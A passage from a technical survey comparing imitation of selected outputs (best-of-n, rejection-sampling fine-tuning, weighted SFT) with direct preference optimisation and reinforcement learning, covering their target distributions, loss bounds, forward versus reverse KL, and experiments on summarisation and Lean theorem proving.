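The theorem gives limited support for equivalence in practice. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with response length. At δ = 0.1, a 50-token response needs 148 draws and a 200-token response needs about 485 million. Lambert's 10 to 30 draws correspond to a tiny divergence per token in a long response. Also, only the divergence per token has to vanish, so the divergence between whole responses could keep growing as long as it grew more slowly than their length.

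The independence assumption is also unrealistic, and best-of-n does not preserve independence. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a response has two tokens, and the best token has a base probability of 0.2 in each position. Best-of-2 produces it in each position with probability 0.334. If the positions were independent, both would contain it with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078. The tilted distribution would keep the positions independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, provided that the reward is still a sum of local terms.

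The same paper also gives the exact condition for agreement on a single output when no two outputs share a reward. Best-of-n equals a tilted distribution if and only if the fraction of base outputs with a reward below r is

F(r) = exp((r − b)/(β(n − 1)))

up to some maximum reward b. In other words, outputs must become exponentially rarer with distance below a hard ceiling. The reason is that best-of-n multiplies the probability density of an output by n × Fⁿ⁻¹, and only this form of F turns that factor into exp(r/β) times a constant.

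The two targets can differ considerably under other reward distributions. Suppose the rewards of base outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-10 outputs then have a mean reward of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the base, 1.40, has a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1. Tilting achieves the higher average reward, but best-of-10 is more consistent and wins more often against the base model (0.91 versus 0.88). Which target is better therefore depends on whether the developer cares about average reward or win rate.

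Numerical tests suggest that the two targets are often close. Yang and colleagues generated base models and rewards at random. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence from best-of-n to the tilted distribution was at most 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5. Random rewards are weak evidence about learned ones, but these results make it unlikely that the difference between the targets alone explains a large difference in performance.

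### When a verifier supplies the reward

With right-or-wrong rewards, rank and size carry the same information, and the two targets come closest. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct output by exp(1/β) before renormalising. Suppose again that a verifier accepts C and D, which together have a base probability of 0.3. The tilted distribution is correct with probability 0.54 at β = 1, 0.98 at β = 0.2 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. C remains twice as likely as D at every β. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β goes to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered distribution, which is RFT's target when it keeps every correct sample.

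Some developers drop the KL penalty by setting β to exactly zero, and the two targets then no longer agree. The objective becomes the probability of a correct answer, so a model gets the same score whether it always produces C, always produces D, or mixes the two. The filtered distribution is one of infinitely many optima, and the details of training determine which one the model reaches.

Even with a small positive β, the two methods approach the target differently. Kruszewski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence to the tilted distribution, whereas RFT minimises the forward KL divergence to the filtered one. The two methods agree if the model can match the target exactly. A later section covers the case where it cannot, including their theorem-proving experiment.

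Small changes to the filter also change the target. Chaudhry kept each distinct correct answer once, a common way to remove repetition. With many draws in the toy example, this gives C and D equal shares of the dataset instead of two thirds and one third. Anil and colleagues show that removing duplicates is equivalent to giving a higher reward to correct outputs that the base model seldom produces. Removing them may be sensible, but the target is then no longer the limit of the tilted distribution.

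The first premise is therefore true for exponential acceptance, true in the limit for a plain verifier filter, and only approximately true for best-of-n. It concerns only the targets, so SFT and reinforcement learning may not produce equally good models even when they share a target.

### Learning a reward model first, or doing without one

"Direct" has a narrower meaning in the name DPO than in "direct optimisation". *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses it to mean training on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF uses both and is still direct optimisation, so direct optimisation can be done with or without a learned reward model.

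In principle, the reward model is unnecessary. It cannot add information to the comparisons that trained it, and it may lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under idealised conditions. The most important condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, where the language model's implied reward is β × log(q/p). The proof also assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the language model can represent the solution.

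Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the equality held in practice when summarising online posts. They trained a reward model and an ordinary DPO model on the same comparisons, starting both from the same SFT model. The online version of DPO sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people, and a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates.

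| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training time does not explain the difference, because DPO and online DPO from the SFT model took the same number of gradient steps. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the smaller model's win rate only to 52.2%. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier.

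Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If a network learns simple functions from less data, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a model that writes good summaries. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a language model that is optimal for that simple reward, whereas DPO has to learn the more complex task of writing summaries from the comparisons alone.

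If this hypothesis is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing, and two further experiments are consistent with that. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It also gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A judge must in effect know the reference to compute this score, and a writer that knew the reference could copy it. The models had not reached a ceiling, because a second pass of DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one family of small models on one kind of task.

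Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the statistical advantage in a constructed case. A model outputs two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that favours sparse solutions has an estimation error of at most about √(k log d / n), whereas DPO's error is at least about d/n. DPO does worse because the first token's probability must reflect both its own reward and the rewards that the second token is likely to bring. These later rewards depend on the base model, and including them means that what DPO has to learn is no longer sparse.

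The proof assumes linear models and treats the parameters for the second token as already known. Ignoring constants, the two bounds cross at n = d²/(k log d) comparisons, and they show an advantage for the reward model only on datasets smaller than that. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the limit is about 14,500 comparisons.

Shi and colleagues also prove that neither approach is always better when data are unlimited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the optimal distribution, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is limited, the reverse is true. They found the same pattern with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where they limited the language model by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. In separate tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons,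 an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implied reward did, especially when data were scarce.

Selection and imitation can use the same reward model, so none of this is an argument against them. Swamy and colleagues found that choosing the best of n summaries with a separately trained reward model gave better summaries than choosing with the rewards implied by DPO. A developer who selects outputs with a good reward model therefore already has the benefit of learning the reward first.

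## Whether a better training loss means better outputs

Training usually stops before a model reaches its target distribution, so it also matters whether each improvement in the training loss makes the outputs better. For imitation of selected outputs, a short derivation gives a partial guarantee that it does.

### The SFT loss as a bound on expected reward

Suppose a verifier gives each output y a reward r(y) of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The expected reward of the model in training, q, is then its probability of answering correctly. The kept examples come from the base model p, so the derivation rewrites this probability as an average over p's outputs:

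Σ q(y) × r(y) = Σ p(y) × u(y) × r(y), where u(y) = q(y)/p(y)

The ratio u is an importance weight, which corrects for sampling from p instead of q. For every positive number u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting the right-hand side for u gives

expected reward ≥ Σ p(y) × r(y) × [1 + log q(y) − log p(y)]

Training changes only the log q(y) term, and r(y) removes the incorrect outputs. The bound is therefore a constant plus the acceptance rate times the average of log q(y) over the kept outputs. That average is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, so minimising the SFT loss maximises a lower bound on expected reward. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) adapts this derivation from older work on reinforcement learning to explain why SFT on filtered data often performs well.

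The bound is exact when q equals p, because every importance weight is then 1. So any model with a lower SFT loss than the base model must also be correct more often, provided the loss is computed over the full distribution of kept outputs and not just a small sample. However, the bound cannot rank two models that both improve on the base model. The table shows this for the toy example with a verifier that accepts C and D.

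| Model | Probability of C | Probability of D | SFT loss | Lower bound | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Distribution of kept outputs | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1 |

Model 2 is correct more often than model 1 but has a much higher loss, because it rarely produces C, which makes up two thirds of the kept outputs. The last row shows that the bound loosens as the model moves away from its sampler. Even at the lowest possible loss, the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 0.66, while the true accuracy is 1. In practice, according to Le Roux and colleagues, training without negative examples keeps the model close to the one that produced the samples, which limits progress until the developer samples again.

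The same derivation works for graded rewards that are never negative, with each example weighted by its reward. Qin and Springenberg implement this by including an example once for every quality threshold it passes. In the toy example, each B the base model produced would appear once, each C twice and each D three times. The resulting target gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and its average reward is 2, compared with 1 for the base model.

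### Tightening the bound

To make the bound tighter, Qin and Springenberg introduce a third distribution, s. They split the importance weight q/p into (s/p) × (q/s) and apply the inequality only to the second factor. This gives the SFT objective with each kept example weighted by s(y)/p(y). The bound is now exact when s equals q, so they use a slightly outdated copy of the model as s and refresh it during training. They call this importance-weighted SFT.

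A choice between two levers illustrates the difference. The left lever pays out half the time, the right lever always pays out, and the sampler pulls each equally often. Successful pulls of the right lever are therefore twice as common in the kept data, so a model trained with ordinary SFT pulls it two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With importance weights, the first round of training gives the same 2:1 odds, but the weights then double the odds to 4:1, then 8:1, and so on until the model always pulls the right lever. The kept data are enough for this because comparing them with the sampler's known probabilities shows how often each lever succeeds.

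The weights are much harder to control for long responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and a few examples can dominate the training. Qin and Springenberg warn that unbounded weights can grow out of control or effectively discard much of the data, so they clip and scale down each token's contribution. This makes training more stable but loosens the bound.

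Qin and Springenberg tested the method by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 curated examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. Compared with earlier results for ordinary SFT on the same dataset, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, and from 94.4% to 94.8% on the MATH 500 problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to three more correct answers. The results support the weighting scheme in practice, but the experiment does not meet the conditions of the derivation, because a different model had written the examples and the researchers had to use the starting model's probabilities in place of the sampler's.

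In simulated robot control, weighting helped most when the data were of mixed quality. On one walking task, ordinary SFT scored 58.8, quality-weighted SFT scored 66.2, and SFT with both quality and importance weights scored 75.8. The best reinforcement-learning method tested scored 81.8. On data from expert controllers, the three versions of SFT were nearly equal. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found that importance-weighted SFT trained much like its own method, which limits the size of each update, but performed worse by the end.

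### Other weighting schemes, and their instability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that the SFT gradient is a policy gradient in which the reward for reproducing an example is divided by the model's probability of producing it. Unlikely examples can therefore cause very large updates. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. A token with probability 0.01 then has a hundredth of its former influence, and one with probability 0.9 keeps nine tenths.

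Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). DFT also beat SFT on the other four models.

The method is less reliable elsewhere. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that DFT corresponds to a choice of s that gives a tighter bound than SFT's. But they find that DFT makes the model drift from its starting point, because it gives more weight to examples that are already likely, which makes them more likely still. They add a KL penalty to limit the drift. The table gives average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples.

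| Training | Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| DFT with KL penalty | 42.0% | 28.8% |

On the medical questions, the model did worse after DFT than before training. With 100,000 examples, DFT reached 38.1%, compared with 35.7% for SFT, so the decline may be specific to small datasets.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, observed the same feedback directly. During DFT, the probabilities of tokens that the model had initially favoured approached one, while those of the tokens it had ranked lowest fell towards zero. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model breaks the loop. In the same medical setting, this raised accuracy to 35.8%, above SFT. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@16 (the probability that at least one of 16 answers is correct)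 was 14.8 points higher than with weights from the current model.

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because updating the weights as the model changes is what keeps the bound tight, and frozen weights are not updated. In *VCORE* (2025), weights chosen to reduce the training loss as quickly as possible, without drawing on reinforcement learning, also generalised better than both DFT and importance-weighted SFT. The policy-gradient comparison also does not determine which examples should get more weight. DFT gives more weight to what the model already assigns high probability, whereas *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same comparison to give less weight to examples the model already handles well. Reweighting can clearly improve SFT, but a tighter bound on expected reward is not a good predictor of which scheme will work best.

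### Two tests for a training objective

Zhang and Ranganath ask more generally when progress on a training objective means progress on win rate. They define two properties.

- **Win-rate correspondence:** if one model scores better than another on the objective, it also has a higher win rate.
- **Win-rate consistency:** the model that scores best on the objective has the highest possible win rate.

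Correspondence matters throughout training because it means that every improvement in the objective also raises the win rate, while consistency concerns only the end point. If the objective is the win rate itself, it has both properties.

Zhang and Ranganath allow the win rate to be an average of any increasing function of the preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, average reward is one such variant, up to a constant, so reinforcement learning without a KL penalty also passes both tests. All the variants have the same optimum under Bradley-Terry, but they can rank suboptimal models differently. In the toy example, a model that produces D with probability 0.52 and A otherwise has an average reward of 1.56 and an ordinary win rate of 0.59. A model that splits its outputs equally between B and C has a lower average reward, 1.5, but a higher win rate, 0.60.

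SFT on preferred outputs fails both tests. It fails consistency because, by the win-rate theorem, its target can win at most two thirds of comparisons with the base model. It fails correspondence because a model with a much higher win rate can also have a much higher training loss. In the toy example with a noise-free judge and SFT on the winners of pairs, the base model has a win rate of 0.50 and an SFT loss of 1.50. A model that produces D with probability 0.97 and each other output with probability 0.01 has a win rate of 0.94 but a loss of 3.74.

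A lower DPO loss does not guarantee better outputs either, even though DPO has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One reason is that the training comparisons may not include the outputs the model produces. If they only compare C with D, for example, the loss does not constrain the probabilities of A and B. A model that produces A with probability 0.976, C with 0.010 and D with 0.014 therefore reaches the minimum DPO loss for β = 1, but its win rate under the Bradley-Terry judge is only 0.32, because it almost always produces A, the worst output.

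Collecting fresh comparisons from the current model does not solve the problem. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three possible outputs, X, Y and Z, where a judge prefers X to Y with probability 0.9 and Y to Z with probability 0.6. Each comparison is between an output from the model being trained and one from the base model. With β = 1, the listed models compare as follows.

| Model | X | Y | Z | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from base |
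|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.52 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Model 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

(Zhang and Ranganath print a win rate of 0.67 for model 1, but the probabilities they list give 0.78. Either figure supports their conclusion.)

Model 1's outputs win far more often than the base model's, but its DPO loss is higher. DPO estimates the preference between two outputs from how much training has changed their probabilities. Training has made Y extremely rare in model 1, so the estimated chance that Y beats Z is 0.4%, when the true chance is 60%. This error adds a lot to the loss but has little effect on the quality of the model's outputs.

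Adding a KL penalty to the win rate weakens both properties. A better score then guarantees only that the win rate is higher or that the model is closer to the base model. The optimum has the highest win rate only among models that are no further from the base. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty meets both weaker conditions for the variant of win rate it optimises. DPO meets the condition on the optimum, but a lower DPO loss still doesn't guarantee either improvement. Model 2 has a lower DPO loss than model 3, but it has a lower win rate and is further from the base model.

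Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers who use DPO should choose when to stop by measuring the win rate and not by the loss.

### Testing the predictions on a language model

By these tests, reinforcement learning should do best, followed by DPO and then SFT. Zhang and Ranganath compared the three using Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the same OpenAssistant and Anthropic data they used to test the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment had four steps.

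1. They fine-tuned the model on all the responses in each dataset, preferred or not. The starting model then approximated the distribution that the pairs came from, as the win-rate theorem requires.
2. They trained a second copy of Pythia-2.8b to judge pairs. It agreed with held-out human labels 68.8% of the time. To imitate a more opinionated judge, they sharpened its probabilities, so that a preference of 0.6 became 0.88.
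3. They replaced the human labels with this judge's preferences. The judge was therefore an oracle: its preferences were the truth by definition, and the final evaluation used it too.
4. They trained models with SFT on preferred responses, DPO and reinforcement learning, and measured each one's win rate against the starting model on 100 test prompts. They compared the results with the win rates expected from the target distributions.

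For reinforcement learning they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. For each dataset they tried all 36 combinations of three win-rate variants, four values of β, and three sources of preference probabilities: a Bradley-Terry reward model, a predictor that sees both responses, and the oracle.

The plot of expected against observed win rates, which covers the OpenAssistant dataset, shows that SFT performed as predicted. DPO also did so with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, but fell short with a weak one. Reinforcement learning fell well short of its prediction. Errors in the reward model cannot be the main reason for this, because using the oracle directly made the results worse.

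| Reward in reinforcement learning | Dataset | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | OpenAssistant | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| Oracle | OpenAssistant | 49.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Learned reward model | Anthropic | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |
| Oracle | Anthropic | 42.0% | 55.1% | 50.3% | 48.6% |

The win rate did not rise steadily as β fell, and the oracle did not consistently do at least as well as the learned reward, although theory predicts both. In 19 of the 72 combinations across both datasets, the win rate ended below 50%, so training had made the model worse according to the judge that defined success. No variant of win rate was consistently better than the others.

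A further comparison points to optimisation as the cause. Zhang and Ranganath took a response from the starting model and subtracted its reward from each reward used in training. On average, this shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount, so it does not change the target, but it adds noise to the gradient. On the Anthropic data with β = 0.001, the win rate was 51.8% with the subtraction and 70.5% without it. On OpenAssistant with β = 0.1, it was 73.1% with the subtraction and 66.7% without it. Differences this large between objectives with the same target are strong evidence that these runs were not reaching it.

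Training loss was also a better guide to win rate than any choice of objective. Across the reinforcement-learning runs, lower loss went with a higher win rate. The rank correlation had a p-value of 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for β and 0.97 for the source of preference probabilities. This is surprising because changing β or the variant of win rate also changes the scale of the loss. The result shows that runs that optimised their objective more successfully tended to produce better models, but it does not explain why those runs were more successful.

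The experiment is good evidence that a better objective can produce worse outputs than one that is easier to optimise, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Zhang and Ranganath used one implementation of PPO, chose its learning rate from three values on OpenAssistant alone, and left most other settings at their defaults. With 100 test prompts, many of the OpenAssistant results have standard errors of more than three points, so small differences there mean little. A larger model or a better-tuned algorithm might come closer to its target. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, beat ordinary DPO even at 2.8 billion parameters. Their method did not use PPO, which suggests that the shortfall in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment may be due more to the algorithm than to the goal of optimising preferences directly.

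## Covering all good outputs or concentrating on a few

Imitating selected outputs and optimising for preferences directly can produce different models even when they share a target distribution, because a real network rarely matches its target exactly. The training criterion determines which parts of the target the model fails to reproduce. Imitation minimises forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL.

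Whether a model covers all good outputs or concentrates on a few depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. Imitation minimises the divergence from the examples to the model, whereas reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖t), the divergence from the model being trained q to the tilted distribution t.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose again that a verifier accepts C and D in the toy example, so the filtered target gives C a probability of 0.67 and D a probability of 0.33. A model that always produces C has an infinite forward KL, because it never produces D, which the target contains. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.67), or 0.41. Another model samples from the target 99% of the time and produces A otherwise. Its forward KL is 0.01, but its reverse KL is infinite, because the target never contains A. This is why forward KL is often called mass-covering and reverse KL is often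 called mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability.

Language models normally give every possible response some probability, including the wrong ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that reverse KL to the filtered target is then always infinite, so it cannot serve as a training objective. Reinforcement learning aims instead at the tilted distribution, which gives wrong answers a little probability. β then determines the penalty for a wrong answer.

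| Model | A | B | C | D | Forward KL, filtered target | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.73 |
| Concentrated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

If a network could represent only these two models, imitation would select the spread one. Reinforcement learning would select the spread model at β = 1 and the concentrated one at β = 0.1. The switch occurs at β ≈ 0.23, because the concentrated model is correct 23 percentage points more often but its divergence from the base model is 1.01 higher. With no penalty, only accuracy matters, regardless of how the model splits it between C and D.

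Dymetman demonstrates the effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a sequence if the first and last tokens match. The base model's sequences meet this condition 35% of the time. In the trained model, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the model cannot copy the first token directly. It can still produce valid sequences reliably by repeating one token throughout.

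Reinforcement learning finds this solution. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered target gives the six other valid sequences about 49% of its probability. Minimising forward KL within the same restricted family keeps all nine valid sequences, but the resulting model is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. Neither result is satisfactory, and which is better depends on whether the user needs one reliable answer or many different attempts.

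A developer may also want a model to concentrate when it learns from human demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests using reverse KL to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. This method needs new answers from the model during training, whereas ordinary SFT needs only the demonstrations.

### Distributional policy gradients

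Reinforcement learning can also minimise forward KL. The technique, called a distributional policy gradient, samples from the current model and replaces the reward with a number that depends on how far each output's probability is from the target. Let f(y) be the filtered target's probability for output y. For forward KL, the number is

f(y)/q(y) − 1

A correct output gets a high score if the model produces it too rarely and a negative score if the model produces it too often. An incorrect output always gets −1. Kruszewski and colleagues call this score a pseudo-reward because it changes as the model does.

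They extend the method to the alpha-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. Its parameter α is unrelated to the acceptance rate in earlier sections. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence is

[1 − Σ q(y)^α × f(y)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

The divergence approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. At α = 0.25, it is 0.37 for the spread model in the table above and 0.69 for the concentrated one. At α = 0.9, the spread model has the higher divergence, at 2.53 compared with 0.57.

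Kruszewski and colleagues prove a decomposition that explains the reversal. If m is the model's accuracy, the divergence equals

(1 − m^α) / (α(1 − α)) + m^α × D

where D is the alpha-divergence between the model's correct outputs, taken alone, and the target. The first term measures wrong answers and the second measures how badly the model divides its probability among the right ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite, so accuracy decides almost everything.

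Their training method, α-DPG, uses the pseudo-reward

min[ (f(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 ]

Suppose that after training, the toy model produces C with probability 0.8, D with probability 0.1, and A and B with probability 0.05 each. C is now too common and D too rare.

| Method | A or B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | −1 | −0.17 | 2.33 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | −1 | −0.13 | 1.47 |
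| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | −1 | −0.09 | 0.83 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | −1 | −0.0002 | 0.0012 |

At low α, the update moves probability from C to D. At α = 0.999, both correct outputs score almost 0 and the incorrect ones −1. Adding 1 to every score does not change the expected gradient, so the update is practically the ordinary policy gradient.

The ratio f/q can be enormous for a correct output that the model has almost stopped producing, so the limit of 10 keeps a single such sample from dominating an update. At α = 0 the limit takes effect when an output is more than 11 times too rare, and at α = 0.25 when it is more than about 25 times too rare. Without it, training is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. However, the limit means that training at the lowest values of α no longer exactly minimises the corresponding divergence, and it affects the outputs that the model is closest to no longer producing.

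Computing f also requires the base model's acceptance rate for each prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it from the four answers sampled during training, using importance weights. Estimating it from 128 base-model answers instead brought no clear benefit.

RFT is a special case of this method. The gradient of the forward KL is minus the sum, over all outputs y, of f(y) times the gradient of log q(y). Distributional policy gradients estimate this sum by sampling from the current model q and weighting each output by f(y)/q(y). Another way is to sample from the base model p and weight each output by f(y)/p(y). This second weight is zero for an incorrect output and the same for every correct one (in the toy example, 0.67/0.2 for C and 0.33/0.1 for D, both about 3.33), so using it is equivalent to RFT, which samples from the base model, discards the incorrect outputs and applies SFT to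 the rest.

The two versions have the same expected gradient, so imitation and direct optimisation are more alike than their procedures make them seem. They do use samples differently. In the toy example, RFT discards 70% of its samples no matter how much the model improves, whereas a distributional policy gradient samples from a model that is correct increasingly often. RFT also trains on a fixed pool of outputs, which the model may memorise.

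### An experiment on theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Theorem proving suits the question because a prover can make hundreds of attempts and needs only one to succeed. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 solvable problems, holding out 200 for testing. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with each method for 200 steps, using 512 proofs per step.

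The researchers then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof. The baselines included several policy-gradient methods without a KL penalty (GRPO, ReMax, RLOO and GPG), GRPO with a strong one, GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs, and a method that trains for pass@k directly.

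| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
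| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO made single attempts much more reliable but solved fewer problems overall. The untrained model overtook it at around 16 attempts per problem. With α close to 1, α-DPG performed much like the policy-gradient methods, as the theory predicts. With α = 0.25, it solved the most problems and still improved on the untrained model's pass@1.

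Each problem is worth half a percentage point of pass@256, so some of these differences are tiny. The best setting, α = 0.25, solved 177 problems, the untrained model 173 and GRPO 162. The gap of 15 problems between α = 0.25 and GRPO is substantial, but the gain of four over the untrained model is weak evidence. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered the count from 172 to 163. The theory does not predict this drop, so the results for individual settings are clearly noisy, and the general trend across 13 settings is more convincing.

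Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual problems. After GRPO, many that the model had solved in 20% to 80% of attempts became easy, with at least 80% of attempts correct. But the total number solved fell from 173 to 162, so at least 11 problems that the model had solved before became unsolvable. With α = 0.25 or a strong KL penalty, fewer problems became easy, and only three became unsolvable.

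According to a summary post, *Distribution Matching Prevents Mode Collapse in Training Reasoning Models* (2026), "unsolvable" here means that the model found no correct proof in 256 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of being counted as unsolvable, so the model may still be able to solve some of the lost problems, only less often.

The proofs themselves also became less varied. The entropy of their premises (the earlier results that a proof relies on) was 4.14 for the untrained model, 3.87 after α-DPG with α = 0.25, and 2.60 after GRPO. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

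The experiment did not include RFT as a baseline, so it does not directly compare selection with direct optimisation. Its forward-KL results come from a method that samples from the current model throughout training. They show that direct optimisation can preserve variety if its objective rewards coverage, but they do not establish that selection and imitation would have solved as many problems.

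### Mixing the two directions

An earlier method combined both divergences for a different target. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained models to imitate best-of-n, so that a single draw would be as good as the best of several. They minimised

(1 − w) × forward KL + w × reverse KL

where both divergences are between the model and the best-of-n distribution, and w is between 0 and 1. This mixture is known as the Jeffreys divergence.

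Each training step combines an imitation update with a reinforcement-learning update. The forward-KL part is SFT on best-of-n samples. The reverse-KL part is a policy gradient on the rank-based reward that best-of-n implies, where each output's rank is estimated from a sample of base-model outputs. Reverse KL to the target is finite because best-of-n, unlike a verifier's filter, gives even the worst output a small probability.

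Sessa and colleagues compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 using a T5 language model to summarise news articles, with n = 8. Using only forward KL or only reverse KL left the other divergence high, while the equal mixture lowered both. The mixture also raised the average reward rank about as much as reverse KL alone, and more than forward KL alone. Results for n = 4 and n = 16 were similar.

The models are now old and small, but the comparison is unusually well controlled, because all three versions had the same target, starting model and reward. The differences must therefore come from the fitting criterion, including its effect on the course of training. The lower reward under forward KL also counts against the second premise of the argument for equivalence, because imitating best-of-n samples did not give the model the full quality of best-of-n.

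When n is large, this method needs a lot of compute to sample from the target, and small errors in the estimated ranks have large effects. Sessa and colleagues therefore also imitated best-of-2 repeatedly, updating the comparison model as training progressed. In principle, M such rounds are equivalent to best-of-n with n = 2^M.

### Whether reverse KL causes the loss of variety

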